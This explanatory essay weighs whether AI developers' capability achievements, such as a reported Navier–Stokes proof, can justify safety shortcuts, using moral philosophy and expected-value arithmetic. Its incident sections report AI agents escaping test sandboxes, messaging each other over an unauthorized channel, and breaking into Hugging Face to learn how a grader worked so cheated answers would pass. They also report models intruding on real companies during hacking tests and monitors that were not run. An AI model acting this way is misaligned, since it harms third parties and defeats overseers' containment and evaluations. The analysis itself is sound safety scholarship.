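# Whether AI Developers' Capability Achievements Can Justify Safety Shortcuts

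## What is being claimed when results are said to justify a shortcut

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and are used in science and medicine. Some of these companies have also shortened safety tests, weakened pledges or run models with safeguards switched off, and their defenders often cite the achievements as justification. Whether the achievements justify these shortcuts depends partly on the ethical question of what risks a good result entitles anyone to take, and partly on the factual question of what the companies would have given up by taking the precautions they skipped.

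The achievements and the lapses became public in the same week of September 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for some 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid in smooth motion could, under those equations, reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can if a smooth force pushes it in the right way. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents (copies of the model that could run code and message one another) working at once, and it found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Putting the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check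 every step, took another 17 hours.

OpenAI's researchers were euphoric, and people inside the company saw the proof as a win in a commercial race, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. That same Tuesday, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned over what he called a gamble with people's lives, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). On Wednesday, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into outside systems during a test, which The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* traced to January. On Friday, outside researchers tied OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a service that hosts code libraries, according to Deutscher's *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI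 agents* (2026). By Saturday, the heads of four large AI companies had agreed that development should slow.

None of the break-ins disclosed that week involved the work on the Navier–Stokes theorem, and OpenAI wrote that it had kept its usual safeguards, including monitoring and isolation, in place throughout. The assurance is the company's own, and it compares the safeguards only with those OpenAI normally uses. If it is accurate, the year's most celebrated result did not depend on a shortcut.

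### What counts as a shortcut

A capability achievement is a new thing that an AI system can do, or a result that someone obtains with it, such as a proof or a drug candidate. People can disagree about its worth, as they do in the Navier–Stokes case. Mathematicians accept the proof, but several said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Human mathematicians were also closing in. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after one by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. About a month later OpenAI posted more than 700 further papers, some of which, according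 to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, made advances on three other Millennium problems. Achievements on that scale are substantial even if mathematicians learn little from one manuscript.

A developer takes a safety shortcut when it skips, shortens or weakens a precaution that it had good reason to take or had promised to take. Dropping a useless test is not a shortcut unless the company had told people it would run the test and they were relying on it. Doing less than its most cautious rival does not by itself mean a company is taking a shortcut.

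A shortcut in the full sense is a deliberate decision to skip a known precaution. A negligent developer makes no such decision but misses a gap that a reasonably careful developer would have noticed and closed. When a developer does everything one could fairly ask and harm still follows, the harm is an accident.

Real incidents can mix deliberate choices with mistakes. In the four break-ins that Anthropic has disclosed, it deliberately ran its models without their usual cyber safeguards, which it describes as standard for tests of hacking ability. A misconfiguration in a test environment built by an outside partner then accidentally connected the models to the open internet. Whether that was negligence or bad luck depends on what checks a careful company would have run beforehand. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model without cyber safeguards had internet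 access by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The review that missed the January case used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, partly because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, and it overlooked some that mattered. Anthropic chose speed over thoroughness in that review, but the choice served disclosure and produced no new capability.

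A reason can justify only what somebody chose, so in judging whether the year's hacks can be justified, it matters a great deal whether they came from uncontrollable technology or from old-fashioned negligence. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, calls that difference irrelevant, and he may be right for his purpose, which is to explain why a call to slow down found a ready audience. No one connected those Claude models to the internet for the sake of a theorem or a drug, so neither could have been the reason for doing it. A defender can instead try to justify the pace of testing. A company that decides to test many models quickly with few staff makes such mistakes more likely, and it can have good or bad reasons for that decision.

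### Three claims that people run together

Someone who argues that results justify a shortcut may be making any of three claims. The prospective claim is that, at the time of the decision, the good the developer could expect was large enough to make the risk right to take. This claim depends on a sound forecast, not on how things turned out. The redemption claim is that a splendid result justifies the risk afterward, whatever the odds were at the time. The leniency claim is about the developer's standing, and amounts to asking that a company with a fine record be treated more gently when it slips.

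One of these claims can hold without the others. Suppose a company cuts a model's safety test from six weeks to two so that a hospital can start using the model to look for a new antibiotic. An outbreak is killing patients every week, the skipped tests cover a small and well-understood fault, and this is the company's first model. Given everything anyone knows at the time, cutting the test is right. Then the search finds nothing. The prospective claim is still true, but the company has no result to justify the shortcut in hindsight and no track record to cite.

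In a variant of this case, there is no outbreak, the untested fault is serious, and the company cuts the four weeks only to get ahead of a rival. That is a bad bet, but by luck the fault never occurs, and the hospital finds a drug that saves thousands of people. If a result can ever redeem a reckless choice, this one does. Yet the bet was still bad when the company made it, and the newcomer has no record that could earn it leniency.

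In the final case, the bet is still bad and the search fails, but the company has a ten-year record of releasing carefully and promptly reporting its own faults. The decision was still wrong, but a regulator might reasonably settle for a warning because of that record.

The leniency claim is also hard to reconcile with the prospective one. Nobody needs leniency for doing the right thing, so a company that asks for it concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that the shortcut was wrong. The kind of record it cites also matters. Ten years of careful releases suggest that a lapse was out of character. A company that instead cites ten years of brilliant theorems is asking for gratitude, since theorems don't show how careful it usually is.

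### Justification, excuse and offsetting

The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, distinguishes justifications from excuses using answers to the question "Why did you hit him?" A man who answers that the other was strangling him offers a justification, because he claims that hitting was, all things considered, the right thing to do. If he answers that he finally lost his temper after an afternoon of taunts, he offers an excuse. He grants that hitting was wrong and asks people to see it as an understandable human reaction. J. L. Austin (1956) had made much the same distinction: when we justify ourselves, we accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad, and when we excuse ourselves, we admit that it was bad but deny full responsibility.

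Some pleas could be read as either justifications or excuses. Gardner imagines a fire engine that runs a red light on its way to a fire and causes a serious accident. The driver may have acted rightly, given the emergency, or only understandably, under pressure. Legal systems might differ on which, and the answer within one system might depend on how fast the driver was going. A developer that defends rushing a test because a rival was about to release a model may likewise mean that rushing was right, since losing the race would have been worse, or only that anyone in its place would have felt the same pressure. These claims need different evidence, and only the first would give the developer grounds to rush a test again.

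Legal theorists also disagree about whether a justification depends on what the agent believed or on the facts alone. This matters for the redemption claim because a fortunate outcome might justify an act if facts that nobody knew at the time can do so, but not if a justification has to rest on the agent's reasons.

The leniency claim is a form of what lawyers call mitigation, a reason to reduce the punishment after a finding of guilt. In court, mitigation is sharply separated from defence, because a defendant is either convicted or not. Outside the law, Gardner points out, guilt comes in degrees and there is no sharp line between the two, which may be one reason a good record is so easily mistaken for an excuse. The philosopher Marcia Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, distinguishes excusing from forgiving and pardoning. An excuse has to refer to the act and the circumstances in which the agent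 did it, while a pardon can rest on almost anything, including the recipient's popularity with the public.

Offsetting a harm or risk one causes means making up for it by doing a matching good elsewhere, as when a factory owner who pollutes a river pays for a clinic in another town. The owner need only argue that the clinic does at least as much good as the pollution does harm, not that polluting the river was right or that he is less to blame than he seems. Offsetting differs from justification because the offsetting good would have existed without the harmful act, whereas a justifying good has to come about through that act. On OpenAI's account of its safeguards, the Navier–Stokes proof did not depend on a lapse in some other project, so a defender could argue at most that the proof offsets such a lapse, not that it justifies one.

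### Consequences and constraints

How far these arguments can go depends on a disagreement in moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of the value of their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a promise. For a classic utilitarian, who is one kind of consequentialist, breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on people, and having made the promise doesn't matter in itself. On this view, a developer that drops a published safety pledge would have to consider the effects of staff leaving, rivals loosening their own rules and the public no longer believing the next pledge. Dropping the pledge would be only slightly wrong if all those effects were slight.

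Consequentialists disagree about whether to judge an act by its actual or expected outcomes, a question that the encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020) raises. In the antibiotic case, if actual outcomes decide, the company that gambled against a rival and got lucky acted rightly, while the company that hurried during the outbreak and found nothing has no success to justify its risk. If expected outcomes decide, the hurried company acted rightly and the lucky one did not. People who rely on the redemption claim usually assume that actual outcomes decide, often without noticing.

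A moral constraint is a limit on what may be done to people even when breaking it would produce more good. *On Defending Deontology* (1998) lists familiar examples, such as killing the innocent, torture, lying and cheating. It adds that believers in constraints need not think they bind in every emergency, as long as they would refuse to break one for a slightly better world. Constraints plausibly also forbid exposing people to serious danger without their agreement and breaking into their computers. A believer in constraints could still accept a shortcut in a grave enough emergency, while a consequentialist could condemn many shortcuts because the expected harm exceeds the gain. Both therefore need to know what the precaution would have prevented and what taking it would have sacrificed before they can settle a case.

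### The shortcut and AI as a whole

Hindustan Times reports that critics of AI safety campaigners argue that advances in drug discovery, productivity and other fields outweigh the risks of the technology. Even if they are right, it would not follow that any particular shortcut was justified, because the alternative to a shortcut is seldom a world without AI. Usually it is the same achievement with the precaution in place, somewhat later or at greater expense. In that case, the shortcut's marginal benefit is getting the achievement sooner or at lower expense.

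Suppose the drug in the antibiotic case would save 1,000 people a year. Cutting four weeks from the test makes the drug available four weeks sooner, which saves about 77 more lives, or fewer given the chance that the search fails. Those lives are a serious reason to shorten the test, and the company may weigh them against the danger that four more weeks of testing would have removed. It may not count the full 1,000 a year, because patients after those four weeks would have got the drug anyway. Sometimes a precaution would have prevented the achievement altogether, for instance by using up money that the company could not replace. The company may then count the whole benefit, but it has to show that this was its situation.

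The same reasoning applies to people who think AI will do more harm than good. Their belief gives them a reason to want less AI, but it does not show that a particular company was wrong to shorten a particular test.

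## Shortcuts AI companies have taken and the reasons they gave

### Shortened tests

OpenAI gave testers six months to look for dangers in GPT-4, which it released in 2023. By the spring of 2025 it was giving them days, sometimes less than a week, to examine much more capable models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The figures come from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 11, 2025), which cited eight people familiar with the matter. They said the tests had also become less thorough and OpenAI was putting less time and fewer resources into reducing risks, according to a summary of the story, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the new schedule reckless.

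OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That may explain some of the reduction. In 2025, a computer might take an afternoon to run questions that people worked through by hand in 2023, and GPT-4's testers probably had to invent some of their methods as they went along. Other tests are harder to speed up. Safety campaigners worry that a model could make biological weapons easier to develop, as Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) noted. A computer can quickly check whether a model knows the relevant facts, but finding out whether it could guide a beginner through the work takes experts and time. Efficiency also doesn't explain why OpenAI would put fewer resources into reducing the risks that testers found.

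Whether this was a shortcut depends on what the testers would have found with more time. The anonymous accounts can't show that, though they come from people who were in a position to judge.

### Missing and late safety reports

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what risks they found. Google calls its version a model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and chose not to publish a system card, according to All Global News' *OpenAI & Anthropic Researchers Criticize XAI Safety Culture*. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate system card. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card only weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. She said Google wanted feedback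 from a limited release before the full launch and had already tested the model for safety.

OpenAI's argument is reasonable if GPT-4.1 had no dangerous capabilities that an already assessed model lacked, but readers would need the missing report, or something like it, to check. Google's argument is weaker because an experimental label warns users to expect faults but doesn't stop anyone from deliberately misusing the model.

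xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further in July 2025 and released Grok 4 with no system card, although Musk had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). That same month the Grok chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic abuse. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach "completely irresponsible." He wrote that he had hesitated to criticize a competitor, but that xAI had given no information about any safety tests or tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Barak's own employer had skipped a system card three months earlier, which is awkward for OpenAI but doesn't make him wrong about Grok.

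Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It had not published the results. Later that summer, xAI published a risk management framework and its first model card. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the framework would barely reduce risk. For example, to guard against a model pursuing its own aims, xAI required it to be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark, which the critic considered almost irrelevant to catastrophic failures of that kind.

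A developer that publishes no report may still have run the tests, though it's hard to see what it would gain by not writing them up, beyond saving some staff time. If it didn't run them, it took a much larger shortcut than leaving out a report. Much of Barak's complaint was that outsiders can't tell which happened.

### Safeguards switched off inside the companies

The best-documented lapse occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of how well several of its models could hack. The main one was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

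OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze what the agents had done. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the two organizations identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages over a channel OpenAI had not authorized, and 700 of those agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could already produce the answers the test asked for, but they had got them by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could make the answers look legitimate. OpenAI later found that its version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to fool.

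The worst of the intrusion at Hugging Face happened between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did, and disclosed it publicly on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to look at its agents, and on July 21 it announced that they were the attackers.

In late May, before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and the evaluation continued despite an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and hacking tests resumed, but the people leading the response did not understand that agents had been using the service to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI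 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the pattern as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded earlier to some of the signals.

#### Why a developer might test without safeguards

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability. This is a serious reason, because public models come with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. A test with the classifiers on would partly measure the classifiers, and a developer could mistake a well-guarded model for a harmless one. Someone who stole the model or got around its safeguards could then use dangerous abilities that the developer had missed. The developer also needs the results to decide how strong the public version's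 safeguards should be, so switching some of them off for a test can be a precaution.

But that reason applies only to safeguards that interfere with the measurement. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of danger, but did not run them on the evaluation. A monitor that alerts staff when a model leaves the test environment does not make the model worse at hacking inside it. OpenAI estimated in August that the monitoring system it had by then would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident, and the monitors available in July might have done somewhat worse.

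According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and on models its staff were using, which it considered the highest-risk work. It now requires monitoring for all tests in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, though this varies a lot by task. That is a significant expense for a company running thousands of agents, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from running the test.

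Other safeguards are harder to classify. When OpenAI reran the test with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Those additions might also have changed how hard the models tried, so a tester could have had reason to leave them out. OpenAI had tested the closed environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about, so the escape looks closer to an accident, although the failure to watch for an escape looks closer to negligence.

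#### The same problem at other developers

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs, and on July 30 it disclosed the first three of the four break-ins mentioned earlier. In the most serious, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that two of the three affected organizations had noticed nothing until the company contacted them, and that it was still trying to reach the third.

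Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it switched safeguards off to measure what the underlying model could do. It added that this is safe only if the test is properly contained, and this one was not. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, knew that the models could get online. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped. The decision to remove the safeguards was deliberate and defensible, but it relied on containment that nobody had checked well enough.

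Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real, Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run.

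Google kept the incidents quiet because it believed its safety measures had worked, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. It is good that Gemini stopped, and some rivals' models did worse, but it stopped only after the measures meant to keep it offline had failed and it had got into real companies' systems. Irregular says it told the AI companies in late July. If Google found out then, it stayed silent for about seven weeks while competitors were publishing their own cases.

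Meta disclosed a similar break-in in August and attributed it to an outside tester's misconfiguration, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, also had an incident and wrote that its own design choices were partly responsible. Such mistakes can evidently happen without commercial pressure, though it may well make them more common.

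These cases all came from tests, but some researchers think the problem extends to how companies use their models day to day. At a briefing on September 29, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI warned that developers often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards off. Gioino reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) that Chan thought this was "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents but did not name one. Chan also doubted that the tests companies publish before a release reflect where they have been using the model. If he is right, a system card could accurately describe the version the public gets but include little about the risks the company ran for months beforehand.

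### Cases of restraint

Developers have also slowed down for safety, and these cases help to show what precautions cost.

An OpenAI model built to work alone for hours or days disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem about distances between points that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Earlier models gave up and returned to the user when their test environment blocked them, but this one looked for a way out and found it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that OpenAI paused the model's internal use about two months after the proof. Persistence helps with mathematics but is dangerous when an agent runs into a security barrier, so the achievement and the risk plausibly had a common source. OpenAI still had the proof after the pause, but lost whatever work the model would have done in the meantime.

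The Hugging Face incident led to a broader pause. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. Separately, it concluded on August 7 that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to hack at a level its safety framework classes as "Critical." Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company held back Astra's release. OpenAI also suspended much of the internal work involving the model until it could move that work to more secure systems. It described the cost and delays to its research as great but gave no total.

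OpenAI's training pause was the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. The company has since cited the training pause as evidence that it keeps its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't make a system safe enough. The pause is fair evidence of that, although it came only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

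Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts in its review. OpenAI paused training, but Anthropic did not, because it considered its existing safeguards good enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither company stopped developing more capable models.

Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, first to some cybersecurity customers and then to other paying users, with stronger safeguards than it had planned before the July incident. The release began less than four weeks after the August 7 decision, so the precaution meant that customers got the model somewhat later, like the patients in the antibiotic example who would have got their drug after four more weeks of tests.

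Within weeks of the new safeguards, on September 20, an OpenAI agent in training again got onto the internet and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. This time the monitoring worked, and a member of staff acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and no one stopped it by hand for more than two hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. The upgrades OpenAI had made since July were insufficient, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models, in training and in tests, and decided not to resume training the model involved. A few days later it also pulled the release of GPT-6.1 amid security worries, according to Hale's *OpenAI pulls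 new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026).

### The reasons, sorted

The companies' reasons for taking less care fall into four groups: the benefit of the technology, competition, learning from use, and low risk.

The companies rarely cited the benefits of their models as a reason for taking shortcuts. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. That is a reason to develop such models and measure their skills, but not to leave a test unmonitored. No company in these cases claimed that it had skipped a precaution to obtain a mathematical proof or a drug. Outsiders who defend the lapses by pointing to such achievements are offering a justification that the companies did not give.

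Competition is cited more often, though usually by people describing a company's behavior rather than by the company itself. Press accounts linked OpenAI's shorter tests to its race with rivals, while OpenAI cited efficiency. Anthropic cited competition openly in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It argued that pausing alone could leave the world less safe if others continued.

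The third reason is that a developer learns what a model is like by running it. Google wanted feedback on Gemini 2.5 Pro before the full launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to know how well their models could hack without restrictions. Of the four reasons, this one is the most closely related to the shortcuts it is supposed to excuse, at least in the hacking tests, where classifiers would have distorted the results. It does not excuse a lack of monitoring or a failure to check whether a test environment is connected to the internet. It also does not explain a late model card, because Google could have collected the same feedback after publishing the card.

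The most common reason companies gave was that the risk was low. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and ran its monitors on other work that it considered riskier. Anthropic admitted that a hacking test full of fictional companies "may appear to be low-risk." Google saw no need to publicize break-ins that its model had ended on its own.

Someone who appeals to benefit, competition or learning can accept that the risk was serious and argue that it was worth taking, whereas someone who says the risk was low denies that there was much to weigh. If the risk was low, the company may not have taken a shortcut at all, because it had no good reason to take the precaution unless it had promised to. If the risk wasn't low, the company needs another reason for skipping the precaution.

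One of OpenAI's own teams had seen agents on the internet in late May, which counts against the company's estimate in July that the risk was low. The bad outcome alone wouldn't show that the estimate was unreasonable, since unlikely things happen. By September the company knew far more and had installed monitoring that caught the next escape within minutes. Yet its safety case for that training run still "assumed that the model could not access the live internet," according to its incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*.

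## Weighing the expected benefit against the added risk

In October 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*). According to Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things*, he would turn down a guarantee against major hacks, scams and misuse if it meant giving up wide public access, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than harm with the technology. But Stanciuc reports that he also considers some dangers too grave to accept, including a serious loss of control to AI.

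Cybernews' *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*, an opinion piece that shares the anger of the replies, collects several of them. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, said Altman should not be deciding for humanity which bad things it has to accept. Proton, which sells encrypted email, wrote that Altman was happy to accept them as long as they happened to other people. Senator Bernie Sanders asked which bad things Altman meant, and suggested mass unemployment and mass extinction among other possibilities. Pritzker objected to who decides, and Proton to who suffers. Sanders was asking how large the harms might be, and some arithmetic can help answer that question.

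Altman was arguing against letting a single laboratory keep the technology and hand out its benefits. The public would lose a great deal under that arrangement, so it makes sense to compare all the good that wide access does with all the harm. He was not defending shortened tests, and someone who uses his argument for that purpose needs a different comparison, because people still get the model after waiting four more weeks.

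His limit could also mean two things. He may be stating a moral constraint, that no benefit could ever make up for a serious loss of control. Or he may be weighing harms against benefits, as he does with scams, and judging this harm so much larger that hardly any chance of it is worth taking.

### Putting a shortcut into numbers

One can estimate what a shortcut gains by multiplying four quantities, and what it costs by multiplying two:

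Benefit = time saved × share of that time that reaches users × counterfactual share × benefit per year

Cost = added probability of harm × size of harm

On an expected-value view, the shortcut is worth taking if the benefit exceeds the cost.

The time saved is how much sooner the achievement arrives because the developer dropped the precaution. It excludes time the developer could have saved safely, for example by hiring more testers. Users may get only part of this head start, as when a new drug has to wait for a place in a trial. The counterfactual share is the part of the benefit that nobody else would have supplied, so it is small if a rival was about to get the same result. The benefit per year has to allow for the chance of failure, so a drug that would save 200,000 people a year but has an even chance of not working counts as saving 100,000.

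The added risk from a shortcut is only the risk that the skipped precaution would have removed. If a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster with full testing and a 2.1% chance without it, the shortcut adds 0.1 percentage points to a 2% risk that exists either way.

In an example with invented figures, cutting a test saves four weeks, half of that time becomes earlier access for patients, the counterfactual share is 0.2, and the drug would save 100,000 lives a year. The benefit is 4/52 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100,000, or about 770 lives. Dividing this by the number of lives at stake gives the break-even risk, the added probability at which the expected loss equals the gain. That risk is about 8% if the model could kill at most 10,000 people, and about 1 in 10 million if it could kill all 8 billion.

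So whether saving four weeks justifies the added risk depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Even if patients gained the full four weeks and nobody else would have found the drug, the shortcut would save about 7,700 lives. With everyone's life at stake, the break-even risk would then be only about 1 in a million.

The added probability is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, but it has parts that people can argue about separately. A test prevents harm only if the model has a dangerous fault, the test finds it, the developer acts on the finding, and the fault would otherwise have led to disaster. Say the chances of these are 10%, 50%, 100% and 20%. Skipping the test then adds 1 percentage point of risk, which comes to 100 expected deaths if 10,000 lives are at stake. With 770 lives on the other side, the developer should skip the test. (A developer that would release the model whatever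 the test found loses nothing by skipping it either, which is hardly to its credit.)

Lives are a crude unit for this comparison, because the hacks and scams that Altman mentioned mostly cost people money, and much of what people gain from AI is convenience or income. For those cases, one could do the same calculation in money or in years of healthy life, as long as the benefits and harms are in the same unit.

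### What the achievements are worth

Medicine supplies the most sympathetic examples, but the benefits arrive slowly. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug it found with AI to treat lung scarring, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest round of testing before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

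If every later stage takes a fixed time, a drug that enters the process four weeks early comes out four weeks early, even if those stages take years. A queue can erase that head start, because a candidate that arrives four weeks sooner at a laboratory with a year's backlog may wait four weeks longer.

Such queues seem to be growing. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. They conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Where that has happened, getting a model a month earlier mostly adds to the backlog, and users could gain almost none of that month. They would gain much more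 of it from software they can use on the day of release. Getting a model four weeks earlier matters, for example, if it can find security holes that attackers are already exploiting.

Mathematical results are harder to value, and mathematicians disagree about what they are for. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They wrote that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. If they are right, the date that matters for the Navier–Stokes theorem is when people grasp why it works, rather than when the computer finished checking the proof.

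Even someone who values the theorem very highly would struggle to say what harm another four weeks' delay would have done after 90 years of waiting. Perhaps a few mathematicians would have spent another month on approaches that the proof has made pointless. That is a real loss, but it would not justify much danger to anyone's life.

### Bostrom's case for hurrying

All of this assumes that the achievement is one drug or one theorem. A defender of speed may be thinking of AI that is far more capable than any human and could cure most diseases and perhaps stop aging. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make human extinction by AI a serious academic subject, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that developing such an AI is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. Waiting is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people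 die every day.

In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If aging were stopped, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below a third. These are break-even points for life expectancy, and he does not recommend taking such risks. The model does not include the option of waiting.

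A second model adds safety research, which steadily lowers the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe. Everyone in the model also faces a 2.5% chance per year of dying from ordinary causes. Roughly speaking, waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than that year's risk of ordinary death. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best choice in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is to launch at once if the initial risk is 5%, wait eight months if it is 20%, and wait more than nine years if it is 50%. If research makes no progress, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately even at 95%, because waiting wouldn't reduce the risk. But this last result is fragile, because discounting future years at 3% a year changes the best choice to never launching at 95%, and even at 50%.

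The best launch date moves somewhat later if people care less about their thousandth year of life than about their next one. Giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait, moves it earlier.

#### What the models imply for testing

This is a serious argument for building superintelligence reasonably soon, but it gives little support to a company that wants to skimp on tests. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is built, when researchers can study it directly instead of guessing what it will be like. In many of his models, the best course is therefore to move quickly until then and pause for some months, or a few years, before release. The tests that OpenAI cut from months to days come at this stage.

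He also models testing directly. Tests raised the expected value in all eight of his scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. Some of the gain came from holding back systems that kept failing, and some from releasing good systems sooner. In one scenario, testing brought the average launch forward by about two years. He adds that the gain depends on whether the people in charge let the results change their decision.

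He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or into military programs, or a pause that came too early could leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. But most of these dangers come with moratoria imposed by governments or treaties. He thinks a leading developer that spends some of its own lead on extra precautions would face fewer of them, although such leads are now a matter of months.

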